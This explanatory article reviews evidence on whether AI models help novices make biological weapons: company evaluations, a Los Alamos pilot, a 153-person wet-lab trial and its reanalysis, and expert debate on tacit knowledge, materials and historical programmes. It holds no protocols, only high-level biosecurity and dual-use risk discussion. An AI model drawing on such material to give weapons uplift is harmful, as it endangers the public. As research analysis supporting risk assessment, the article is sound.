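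Written questions can test only the part of tacit knowledge that someone can put into words. They can't test what Ho and Berg call somatic tacit knowledge, the physical skill of carrying out an experiment. They also leave out the equipped laboratory, which is expensive to assemble and hard to acquire without anyone noticing. These are the obstacles that the most sceptical specialists care about, and Ho and Berg found that company tests barely addressed them. A 2025 laboratory trial with novices did address physical skill.

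Ho and Berg didn't fully accept the sceptics' case. They doubted that physical skill was as decisive as some people claimed, and noted that plenty of people already have access to laboratories. Their more useful point is that a model that fails a virology exam probably can't help anyone much with virology, while one that passes may or may not be able to. By mid-2025 the leading models had passed nearly all of the public exams, so the exams had stopped being informative when companies most needed them.

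Companies also differed a lot in how much they tested. Anthropic described ten biological tests for Opus 4 and OpenAI described four for its o3 and o4-mini models, while Ho and Berg found none from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. This is unfortunate for public debate, because a company that tests thoroughly and publishes the results gives critics material to dispute and may look alarmist, while one that publishes nothing avoids the argument.

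### Uplift over what?

Reflection AI also ran a trial with people before it released Beam, its first open-weight model. Twenty participants without scientific degrees had five hours to write a plan for recreating a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. An expert graded the plans against 14 criteria. Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6, but one Kimi user, who scored 56, accounted for about 85% of that group's total.

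The trial can't support Reflection's conclusion that neither model offers novices material uplift, because nobody worked with the internet alone. Perhaps all 20 would have scored zero without a model, in which case Kimi K3 helped one novice a great deal. That person may also have been unusually capable and would have done well anyway.

The trial tests whether Beam makes matters worse than they already are. This is a sensible question to ask before releasing an open-weight model, since anyone who finds Beam unhelpful can download Kimi K3 instead. Reflection cautiously concludes that Beam looked slightly less helpful in this sample, which fits the data. But the baseline changes as new models are released. If every new open-weight model helps a little more than the last, each developer can truthfully report no material increase, even though the total increase after ten releases may be large.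 When one person says that a model provides no uplift and another says that it provides a lot, they may be comparing it with different things.

### From test results to announcements

In the announcement passage that Ho and Berg quote, Anthropic called its stricter safeguards for Opus 4 "precautionary and provisional" and wrote that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" (ASL-3 is its name for both a capability threshold and the safeguards that go with it). It didn't claim that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. OpenAI also raised its safeguards as a precaution in July 2025.

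Precaution makes sense here, because a needless safeguard does far less harm than a missing one. Ho and Berg thought that the tests gave no strong evidence that LLMs could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but that Anthropic was still largely justified in taking precautions. These judgements are compatible, because a company's ability to rule out a danger depends on the quality of its tests as well as on how dangerous the model is. If a model passes every exam but the exams don't test laboratory work, the company can't rule out much, whether or not the model is dangerous.

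Even specialists can quickly drop the caution when they retell these results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* says that Anthropic's trials showed "notable uplift" and that this contributed to the stricter safety designation for Opus 4. Both statements are fair, but the paper leaves out that the trial fell well short of Anthropic's fivefold mark and that Anthropic called the designation provisional.

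Anthropic's 2026 system cards divide the threshold into CB-1, which covers help with chemical and biological weapons that already exist in some form, and CB-2, which covers help with novel ones. OpenAI drew a similar distinction in 2024 between wider access to known threats and the creation of new ones, but tested only access because it considered that the more immediate risk. Reflection's trial also used a known virus, and most of the exams test practical knowledge that some experts already have. A speaker who cites such results to warn about an unprecedented engineered pathogen is using evidence about known threats to support a claim about new ones.

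Retellings have exaggerated the reassuring results as well. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes RAND's conclusion that LLMs "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor. He thought this might be overstated, since the exercise had looked only at planning, and he had the same doubt about OpenAI's "at most a mild uplift." RAND was more careful in its full report, which states that the study did not measure how far the models were from being useful to an attacker and advises watching future models.

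The Independent then ran the headline *ChatGPT creator building ‘early warning system’ for AI biological weapon*, adding that the company "says it probably won't happen", which OpenAI hadn't said. OpenAI had reported a small, inconclusive effect for one model, and had written that future systems could possibly provide sizable benefits to malicious people. The article included the warning that the finding was inconclusive, but many people read only headlines. Anyone who remembered this one had reason to feel misled when OpenAI raised its biological safeguards a year and a half later.

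## Do AI models help novices in a real laboratory?

The written studies did not test whether people could carry out laboratory work. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the non-profit that ran the largest laboratory trial so far, compares such tests to a driver's manual, which people can memorise without being able to drive. Until 2025 there was very little evidence about whether AI helped novices in the laboratory. In 2024 Anthropic had people try basic biology procedures, some with Claude and others with only the internet, and found no evidence that Claude helped, according to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026).

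### Ten people at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five could use only the internet.

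Three of the five people with o1 finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If o1 made no difference, luck alone would produce a lead at least this large about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with o1 and three without it had finished, and a chemical analysis found the product in three samples from the o1 group and two from the other. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, so the totals don't show what people could have done without that help.

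The pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues was too small to show whether there was uplift. Their results are consistent with uplift, as they write, but also with no uplift. The researchers learned more from watching people work. They had first tried a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, which often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one.

### Eight weeks with 153 novices

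*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial about fifteen times as large. From June to August 2025, 153 people came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates and about half studied a biological science, but nobody had more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques.

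A statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use LLMs as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The LLM group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. They included Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic had tightened its safeguards earlier that year. Everyone took a four-hour course in using LLMs before the assignment, so no one in the LLM group was using a chatbot for the first time.

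Participants worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory, with no instructions and as many attempts as they liked. Their five tasks together stood in for rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. The virus was harmless and could not copy itself, and the researchers kept the tasks separate, so nobody carried out the whole process. The other two tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, as a warm-up, and measuring genetic material.

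The researchers pre-registered the study, which means they publicly recorded what they would measure before the work began. This stops researchers from trying many measures and then reporting whichever looks best. To blind the assessment, two coordinators collected the samples and mixed those from both groups, so the people who judged them didn't know who had used an LLM.

After the study ended, the researchers lowered their planned threshold for virus production, because the small amounts of material they had supplied made the original too hard to reach. They also replaced their planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. They made both changes before the analysts learned who was in which group, so the changes are unlikely to have favoured either side.

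### What happened

Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) finished all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The researchers had named this in advance as their main outcome, and the difference was far from statistically significant.

The LLM group did better at most of the individual tasks, but fewer of its members finished the core sequence, which required the same person to assemble the DNA and produce the virus. In the LLM group, 14 people produced the virus and 12 assembled the DNA, compared with nine and 14 in the internet group. Four people in the LLM group did both, compared with five in the internet group. With numbers this small, it is largely a matter of luck whether the people who succeed at one hard task also succeed at the other.

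Cell culture, the task of keeping cells alive and growing, gave the clearest sign that LLMs helped. In the LLM group 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the internet group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059, against a preset threshold of 0.05), even though the study used a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit and is easier to pass than the more usual two-sided test.

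When the researchers counted only the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap grew to 79.7% against 62.5% and became statistically significant (P = 0.025). But people who drop out may differ from those who stay, so the comparison of all participants is safer. The LLM group also finished cell culture about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues write in their discussion that LLM access "did improve cell culture performance", which is probably true but claims slightly more than their main analysis supports.

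Participants with LLMs also tended to get further before they failed. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the LLM group had a higher completion rate than the group without LLMs on 21 of them, all but the last step of assembling the DNA. (Active Site reports 16 of 17 in its summary.) This is weaker evidence than it appears, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four, so a few persistent people can raise the count at every step. A statistical model of how far each person got avoids this problem. It estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that LLMs helped people progress.

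Between weeks two and eight, participants in the LLM group lost confidence that the models were helping them, while those in the internet group became more confident that LLMs would have helped. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration, so general discouragement probably doesn't explain the change. Both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey some laboratory skills better than text.

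Some participants may also have used the models badly. Four in ten never uploaded a picture, even though an LLM can sometimes spot a problem in a photograph when a beginner can't describe it. The participants who used LLMs most were not clearly better at growing cells, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that heavy use helped a good deal.

These laboratory results differ greatly from the exam results in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, where novices' odds of a right answer were more than four times as high with LLMs as without. One likely reason is that an exam gives novices a precise question, written by an expert, that they can paste into a chatbot. In a laboratory, they must first work out what to ask and then notice if the answer is wrong.

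### How much a null result can tell us

Of the people with LLMs, 5.2% finished, compared with 6.6% of the people without. The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, is 0.79, so people with LLMs were about four-fifths as likely to finish. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with LLMs cutting the chance of finishing to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Only nine people finished in total, and two more finishers in the LLM group would have raised the ratio to 1.18.

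Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2. This means that if LLMs really doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial had about a 36% chance of finding a significant benefit. If LLMs tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance was 73%.

The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that LLMs had no effect, because a trial like this would usually miss a doubling of the odds. Suppose that before the trial someone thought it equally likely that LLMs doubled the odds and that they did nothing. Learning only that the result wasn't significant should lower that person's probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. Learning the exact counts should lower it further, to roughly 30%, because the LLM group came out slightly behind.

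Because the main result depended on so few people, the researchers also built a model that used every success and failure in all five tasks. The trial therefore has three ratios, which are easy to confuse.

| What the ratio describes | Ratio | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finishing the core sequence, counted directly | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Finishing the core sequence, estimated by the model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
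| Success at a typical single task, estimated by the model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The statistical model assumes that if LLMs help with one laboratory task, they probably help with similar ones. The LLM group led in four of the five tasks, so the model raises the estimate for the core sequence from below 1 to above 1. The last row instead estimates the effect on a typical task of this kind, including tasks that were not in the trial. The intervals in the first and last rows both end at 2.62 by coincidence.

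A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of studies. The statistical model's intervals are credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model's assumptions are right. On those assumptions, there is about an 86% chance that LLMs help with a typical task. But the researchers had not planned this analysis and turned to it because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

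LLMs of mid-2025 probably gave novices modest help with laboratory work, not enormous help. According to the abstract, the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures, but the trial can't rule out a doubling, which many people would call substantial. Sceptics therefore claim too much if they cite the trial as proof that AI is useless to novices. It is still the most direct evidence available, and anyone who cites only the exam results is leaving it out.

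### What people had expected

The researchers had expected a large effect. To decide how many participants they needed, they estimated how many people would succeed in each group.

| Core task | Expected, internet only | Actual, internet only | Expected, with LLMs | Actual, with LLMs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
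| Producing a virus | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

With about 75 people in each group, the trial would have had 90% power if these estimates had been right. Its power was low because the tasks were difficult, not because the planning was careless.

On the individual tasks, the researchers had expected LLMs to add only five percentage points in cell culture, which depends a lot on physical skill and a trained eye, and 27 points in DNA assembly, which involves a puzzle on a computer. LLMs instead helped most in cell culture, and in DNA assembly the LLM group did slightly worse than the other group.

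Outsiders made similar mistakes. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The respondents' median forecasts were that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the LLM group would finish the core tasks. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

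This ranking depends on what one wants to know, though. The virologists' medians imply that LLMs would make success 1.3 times as likely, and the superforecasters' medians imply twice as likely. If the model's estimates are about right, the virologists judged the effect of LLMs more accurately. They misjudged how hard laboratory work is for a beginner, perhaps because they learned it long ago. There were only 17 virologists, so the difference may also be due to chance.

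The trial contradicts the expected effects of LLMs when they are measured in percentage points, but not when they are measured as ratios. In percentage points, its 95% confidence interval runs from 9.9 points worse to 6.9 points better. The researchers had expected a gain of 21.6 points, and the survey's medians were 15 points apart, both well outside that interval. As a ratio, the researchers had expected LLMs to make success about 2.1 times as likely, and the survey's medians imply 2.25 times. Both figures lie inside the interval that ends at 2.62. Critics can fairly say that the experts were wrong about how many people would succeed, but the trial doesn't show that they were wrong about the ratio.

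This is still an embarrassing miss for people who warned about AI and bioweapons. Models had beaten virologists in written tests, and specialists expected this performance to carry over into the laboratory much more than it did. Nobody can judge from a single event whether forecasters are well calibrated, because it takes many predictions to check whether, for example, those given a 70% chance come true about 70% of the time. The people surveyed were also not necessarily the people who gave public warnings. But the researchers and all three groups of forecasters erred in the same direction, and anyone who made the same inference from exam scores in 2025 should now be less confident in it.

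Amodei warned the Senate that AI systems without guardrails might fill in all the missing steps within two to three years. The trial ended just over two years after that warning. Its models had no safety classifiers, and they clearly didn't fill in every step for most novices. This is evidence against the early end of his range, but it doesn't test the later end.

The forecasters didn't change their view of the overall danger very much. Parry and colleagues had asked them how likely it was that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. When 65 of them answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The question included laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so forecasters who never thought that novices with chatbots were most of the risk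 had little reason to change their estimates.

The researchers deserve some credit for publishing a result that went against the large effect they expected when they designed the trial. A warning is easier to trust when people who take it seriously test it and report results that don't support it. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, was one of the trial's funders, but the funders had no authority over the design.

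### The models gave bad advice

The result soon drew two competing explanations: novices may have failed because they lacked tacit knowledge, which no chatbot could give them, or because the models of 2025 were not good enough. Whether the result applies to later models depends on which explanation is right. A better chatbot is little help to someone who lacks manual skill, but it may help a lot if the person failed because the old one was wrong.

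*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how SecureBio and RAND looked for an answer in participants' laboratory notebooks and LLM conversations, starting with the DNA task. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and a suitable way to join them. They could do this entirely on a computer, so the researchers expected LLMs to be good at it.

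In the LLM group, 60 people asked for materials to assemble DNA. According to their notebooks, only 33 used the right pieces in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also used a suitable method. The other 31 could not have succeeded, however skilled they were. The original analysis made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle because it counted 56 people as having asked for the right materials, of whom only 12 (21%) assembled the DNA correctly. Many of those 56 had also asked for wrong pieces, and then used them.

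Twelve successes among 29 people is 41%, almost twice the original rate. Rodriguez and colleagues rightly present this as an upper limit. People who solved the puzzle may also have been more careful in the laboratory, so those who used the wrong pieces might have done worse than 41% even with good advice.

If all 60 people had used the right pieces and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have assembled the DNA. That is 32% of the LLM group, compared with the 18% who succeeded in the internet group. By this rough calculation, better advice alone could have turned the LLM group's slight disadvantage into a substantial advantage. This is a best case for one task of three, and it assumes that the internet group's result would stay the same, but it shows that the 2025 result is weak evidence of what happens when the advice is right.

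Rodriguez and colleagues also tested newer models and report that those from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The newer models also handle badly written questions much better, which is important for novices because they often don't know the right words.

This makes the 2025 trial weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. But the new test doesn't measure laboratory success, and there are reasons to expect a smaller improvement there than the better advice suggests. The test takes place on a screen, like the exams whose results had already misled people. The researchers also checked whether new models repeated the old models' mistakes, which tends to favor the new models because it leaves out any mistakes that only they make. And a participant still has to ask for the advice, believe it and carry it out. In 2025, most participants who grew cells successfully never produced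 the virus, and correct advice about assembling DNA would not have helped them do so.

SecureBio was not neutral either. Nine days before the analysis appeared, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argued that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on people's lack of laboratory experience. Mak worked on both pieces. That doesn't justify dismissing the count, which corrects what looks like a real flaw in how the original paper scored the task. But deciding from a novice's notebook what that person did in a final attempt takes some judgement, so a check by someone without a stake in the argument would be useful.

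### Waiting for a second trial

By early November 2026, nobody seemed to have published a completed laboratory trial of novices using that year's models. A speaker who said at that point that AI models could or couldn't guide a novice through laboratory work was therefore making a forecast.

After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of the LLM group to finish the core tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030, but Rodriguez and colleagues think future studies could find more uplift. The forecasters may have overcorrected, since many had just learned that their earlier forecasts were far too high. They also answered before the transcript analysis came out.

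In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, explains why such studies are rare. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models during it. He thinks a shortage of people who can run such studies is a bigger obstacle than money, and proposes a large trial about every six months, with quicker tests of individual models in between. He also warns that trials may underestimate what models can do, because participants are slow to learn to use them and developers may need months to build useful tools around them.

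A trial can also overstate what novices can do. Hong and colleagues gave their participants the equipment and materials, simplified some of the tasks and never asked anyone to combine them, so even the nine who finished did not show that they could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project. These simplifications helped both groups, and nobody knows whether LLMs would be more or less useful for the parts the trial left out.

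If success rates stayed as low as they were in 2025, a repeat of the same size would again miss a doubling of the odds of success almost two times in three. To detect a doubling nine times in ten, researchers would need about 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as before. They would need fewer if they gave people more time or easier tasks, or if the new models helped a great deal.

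## Why do biosecurity specialists disagree about how easy a weapon is to make?

The dispute over why novices failed in the Active Site trial continues a much older one. Since the 1980s, people have warned that a series of new technologies, from synthetic DNA to gene editing, would let untrained people make biological weapons. Sceptical specialists have repeatedly replied that access to technology was never the main obstacle.

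The sceptics say that biological weapons are hard to make, that they are poor weapons for most purposes, and that information was never the main thing people lacked. These objections often appear together but need separate answers. A better AI model might make a biological weapon easier to produce, but that may not matter much if it is a poor weapon. If information was never the main obstacle, even a perfect chatbot would change very little.

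### What the Soviet programme can show

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University has probably done the most to argue that these weapons are hard to make. She and a colleague interviewed former scientists, technicians and managers from the American and Soviet weapons programmes. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes Vector, a laboratory the Soviet Union set up in the 1970s. Its staff were excellent virologists, and weapons scientists from another institute trained them, but they still needed about five years to learn weapons work. American veterans told her they had needed about twenty years, starting from nothing. She thinks only these two countries have succeeded, and that even their success was rather limited.

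Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, describes a Soviet institute in Russia that designed an anthrax weapon and sent samples and detailed instructions to a factory in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff couldn't produce the weapon until the designers came to work beside them. Even then, they spent three more years adapting the process to local conditions, and the whole effort took five years.

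She concludes that instructions leave out much of what their authors know. Some of this knowledge is personal skill that people may not realise they have, and some belongs to a team and is lost when the team breaks up. The way a secret programme is organised to hide from outsiders also tends to stop its own staff from learning. A group that manages to grow a dangerous agent must still get it through several later stages, each of which needs different skills.

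The Soviet programme is strong evidence that written instructions are not enough, even for professionals. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a chatbot can answer questions, unlike a document. The designers who travelled to Kazakhstan presumably both explained and demonstrated, and it is unclear from the story which helped more. A sufficiently good model could replace some of their help if it was mostly explanation, but not if the staff mainly had to watch and copy.

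The Soviet Union also had a higher standard than a terrorist might, since it wanted weapons that a factory could mass-produce and an army could rely on. A small group planning one crude attack could settle for much less, so it might need less than five years. But it would also lack a state's money, laboratories and experienced designers, which might make it take longer. The Soviet timetable is therefore not much use for estimating how long terrorists would need.

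Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also has an explanation for why experts themselves sometimes say these weapons are easy to make. She asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether a terrorist group could make one, and he said of course. When she asked him to go through the whole process, at each stage he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know. By the end he decided it wasn't so simple. American veterans changed their minds in the same way.

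The virologists who forecast the Active Site results may have made a similar mistake, since they greatly overestimated how many novices would finish. Her exercise has its own bias, though, because almost any project sounds harder after someone has listed all the steps.

### What Aum Shinrikyo can show

Terrorist groups are closer to the case that worries people, but there are very few examples. The best known is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult of the 1990s. According to *Tacit Knowledge*, part of a 2026 series of articles for which Olvera interviewed biosecurity practitioners, the cult had an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. Its members sprayed what they believed was anthrax from a rooftop but harmed nobody.

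Olvera blames Aum's failure on a series of mistakes at different stages, and thinks the cult's specialists made them because they had no experience of this particular work. The case shows that money and science degrees are not enough. But some of the mistakes seem to come more from a lack of knowledge than a lack of skill, and a well-informed adviser might have caught them. Aum is therefore weak support for the claim that information doesn't matter.

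The cult's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 14 people. David Manheim, the founder of a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer that it could have killed many more if the cult had planned the release better. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told the same reporter that people understand the operational side of such attacks less well than the laboratory side. Most tests of AI models focus on laboratory work, so they may miss a model's ability to help with planning, which requires no manual skill.

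In a comment on Olvera's article, a reader who claimed to have worked with DNA blamed the cult's failure on "freakish incompetence" and doubted that others would repeat it. One case isn't enough to show whether the reader is right. Steph Batalis of Georgetown told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, so it is very hard to tell whether lack of knowledge or something else has prevented more.

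Lentzos and colleagues argue from this whole record that if biological weapons were simple to develop, more states and terrorist groups would have achieved satisfactory results. This is a reasonable inference, but attacks could be rare because people try and fail or because hardly anyone tries. AI could matter a lot if people are trying and failing. If hardly anyone is trying, it would matter only if making the weapon easier tempted more people to try.

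### A poor weapon for most purposes

Olvera thinks hardly anyone tries to make a bioweapon partly because disease is such a bad weapon. In the first article of her series, she writes that an attacker can't aim a virus or decide when it will take effect, and that vaccinating your own side in advance is hard to hide. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, she adds that for almost any real goal, a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper, quicker and more predictable. AI makes those easier too, so she doesn't think it has yet changed which weapon a calculating attacker would choose.

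This seems right about attackers with ordinary goals, such as winning territory or forcing a government to change its policy. It is much less convincing about someone who wants to kill as many people as possible, whoever they are, because uncontrolled spread is an advantage to that person. Such a person also has few alternatives, since hardly anything else could kill on the scale of a pandemic, and nuclear weapons are even harder to get. These people are extremely rare, but most warnings about AI and mass death are about them.

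Both sides of this argument can cite Aum Shinrikyo. Its members were willing to kill large numbers of strangers and tried to use disease as a weapon, but they killed the subway passengers with a chemical.

States are also hard to fit into Olvera's account. Lentzos and colleagues note that no deliberate use of disease has ever had a major impact on a conflict, yet the United States ran a bioweapons programme until 1969 and the Soviet Union ran one until the early 1990s. Governments have evidently been willing to spend decades on a weapon with a poor record, so that record doesn't guarantee that nobody will want it. Olvera accepts that new technologies or new kinds of attackers could change the calculation.

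### Was information ever the obstacle?

The most important objection for LLMs is that people never lacked information. In January 2024 the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded that LLMs did not significantly increase the risk, because they offered nothing that wasn't already on the internet. Peppin and colleagues cited this with approval. Lentzos and colleagues wrote much the same later in 2024, and added that lacking the skill to handle living material is a greater barrier than obtaining it, because organisms evolve and behave unpredictably.

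The first half of this argument is much less convincing now, because novices with LLMs do far better in written tests than novices with only the internet. How easily people can find and combine public information evidently matters. Specialists still disagree about the role of skill, and mainly about tacit knowledge.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that AI companies underestimate the danger of their models because the companies wrongly assume that nobody can make a biological weapon without tacit knowledge. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), by a University of Virginia writer, Brent and McKelvey count knowledge as tacit only if people can't easily put it into words. They break laboratory know-how into separate abilities and argue that a model can describe what each one requires.

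Brent and McKelvey's main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian far-right terrorist. He had no scientific training, but he learned from the internet how to carry out difficult chemical work, solved problems as they came up, and built a bomb. They claim that his chemical work was considerably more complex than the laboratory work needed for animal viruses. They also questioned three models from 2024 about producing one known virus, and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that models can already guide motivated people to develop biological weapons.

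Breivik's case shows that a determined amateur can learn a dangerous technical skill alone. But he is one success, and we don't know how many people tried something similar and gave up. Mistakes may also matter less in chemistry than in biology. Olvera points out that a trace of contamination usually does little harm in chemistry, whereas a stray microbe in a biological culture multiplies.

Breivik also built his bomb without an LLM. His case may show that amateurs are more dangerous than sceptics think, but not that AI makes them more dangerous. Nobody followed the three models' advice in a laboratory. When novices tried something comparable with newer models in the Active Site trial, very few finished. The conclusion that models can "already" guide people to a weapon therefore goes well beyond the evidence.

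Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to the kind of definition that Brent and McKelvey use. She thinks analysts treat tacit knowledge as laboratory tips that nobody has written down yet, which makes it easy to conclude that AI can supply them. She accepts that some tacit knowledge is like this, but says people can pass on other kinds only by working side by side for a long time, often without either person noticing what the other has learned.

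Götting's team designed the Virology Capabilities Test to probe hands-on knowledge, and was surprised when OpenAI's o3 model did well on it. He told Transformer that people may call some knowledge tacit because nobody can keep so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience to connect them. If he is right, part of what looked like craft is a very large body of facts, all of which an LLM can hold.

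That probably explains the test results, but it doesn't show how much of laboratory work is like the test. Arguing about which skills count as "tacit" won't settle that either, because whenever a model puts another skill into words, one side can say that the barrier has shrunk and the other that this skill was never the barrier.

### How long does it take to learn?

Jia and colleagues more usefully ask which skills a person needs and how long each takes to learn. They arrange laboratory skills from easy to hard. A beginner can learn simple manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one. Carrying out a whole procedure in order, or recognising a common failure, takes weeks to months. Adapting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and working out the cause of a completely new failure takes years.

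These estimates are fairly close to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's. The factory in Kazakhstan spent three years on adaptation, which fits the range of months to years. The two sides disagree about whether an attacker needs the harder skills. Jia and colleagues say that the simplest route to harm requires only the basic ones, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that every real project runs into local problems that basic skills can't solve.

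Jia and colleagues argue that the basic skills are within reach. They cite the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine that American universities and colleges awarded in 2022, and a competition in which 7,500 students a year, some still at school, engineer biological systems. This shows that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but most of them learned it from teachers in working laboratories, with other people around to notice their mistakes. A person planning an attack would have to do without much of that. Most novices in the Active Site trial failed to finish even with everything they needed on the bench.

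People who work in laboratories also disagree about how hard the simplest tasks are. Olvera writes that students sometimes need more than fifty attempts to learn to move small amounts of liquid properly. The reader who criticised her account of Aum thought such claims were exaggerated, and said that basic hand-eye coordination was enough for most of the work.

Differences in laboratory experience explain only part of the disagreement. Olvera suggests that practitioners are less worried than people who study AI because they know the laboratory better, but Jia and colleagues, who say they have about sixty years of laboratory experience between them, are among the more worried.

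Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that a chatbot that is sometimes wrong may be worse than useless to a beginner, who can't tell good advice from bad. The Active Site trial supports this. Joe Torres, one of its researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". But her argument gets weaker as models make fewer mistakes, which Rodriguez and colleagues think is already happening. Better models won't remove the need for practice at the bench, at least until robots can do the work. Even the most sceptical people Olvera interviewed expected that general-purpose laboratory robots could eventually make expertise much easier to transfer.

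### The sceptics disagree about materials

The sceptics don't agree on what the obstacle was, if not information. Martin Pačesa of the University of Zurich points to materials. In October 2026, in comments to the *Guardian* that Digi24 relays, he compared biological weapons with nuclear ones, saying that any physics graduate could sketch a bomb but asking where they would get the uranium.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers the comparison with nuclear weapons the basic mistake in the debate. Enriching uranium takes expensive, specialised technology that governments can watch, while the materials and equipment for biology have many legitimate uses and are sold commercially. She thinks this difference led officials to conclude wrongly that biological weapons must be easy to make, when the real barrier is expertise.

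Pačesa and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley can't both be right about the main obstacle. If Pačesa is right, governments should concentrate on who can obtain dangerous material. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, governments should worry more about anything that helps people acquire skill, which an AI tutor might one day do.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a paper presenting a set of test questions about dangerous knowledge, responds to the claim that materials and equipment are the real bottleneck. The paper argues that automation and outsourcing may reduce these obstacles in future, that some knowledge helps people get round them, and that a person who knows about more dangerous agents could do more damage if they succeeded. All three points are plausible reasons to keep testing what models know, but they don't show how much the risk has already grown.

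### Forty people or ten thousand?

For her first article, Olvera asked two experts how many Americans could misuse viral genomes if they wanted to. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and thought including industry could multiply that by 1.5 to 3. Michael Montague of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute estimated 40 to 70 people in all. Both started with a large group and removed those who lacked something essential.

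| Assumption | Sharkey | Montague |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting group | about 100,000 | 400,000 to 700,000 |
| Can do basic genetic work | 75% | no separate figure |
| Have the right equipment | 20% to 30% | 10% |
| Know how to do the crucial step | about 33% | 10% |
| Could work unnoticed for hundreds of days | no separate figure | 1% |
| Result of multiplying | 5,000 to 7,500 | 40 to 70 |

Sharkey's result in the table is lower than the one Olvera reports because the table corrects a mistake in the published arithmetic. Seventy-five per cent of 100,000 people is 75,000, and 20% to 30% of those is 15,000 to 22,500. Olvera gives 20,000 to 30,000 at this step, which is 20% to 30% of the original 100,000, so somebody probably forgot to apply the 75%. A third of the corrected figure is 5,000 to 7,500. The mistake makes little difference, given how rough the assumptions are.

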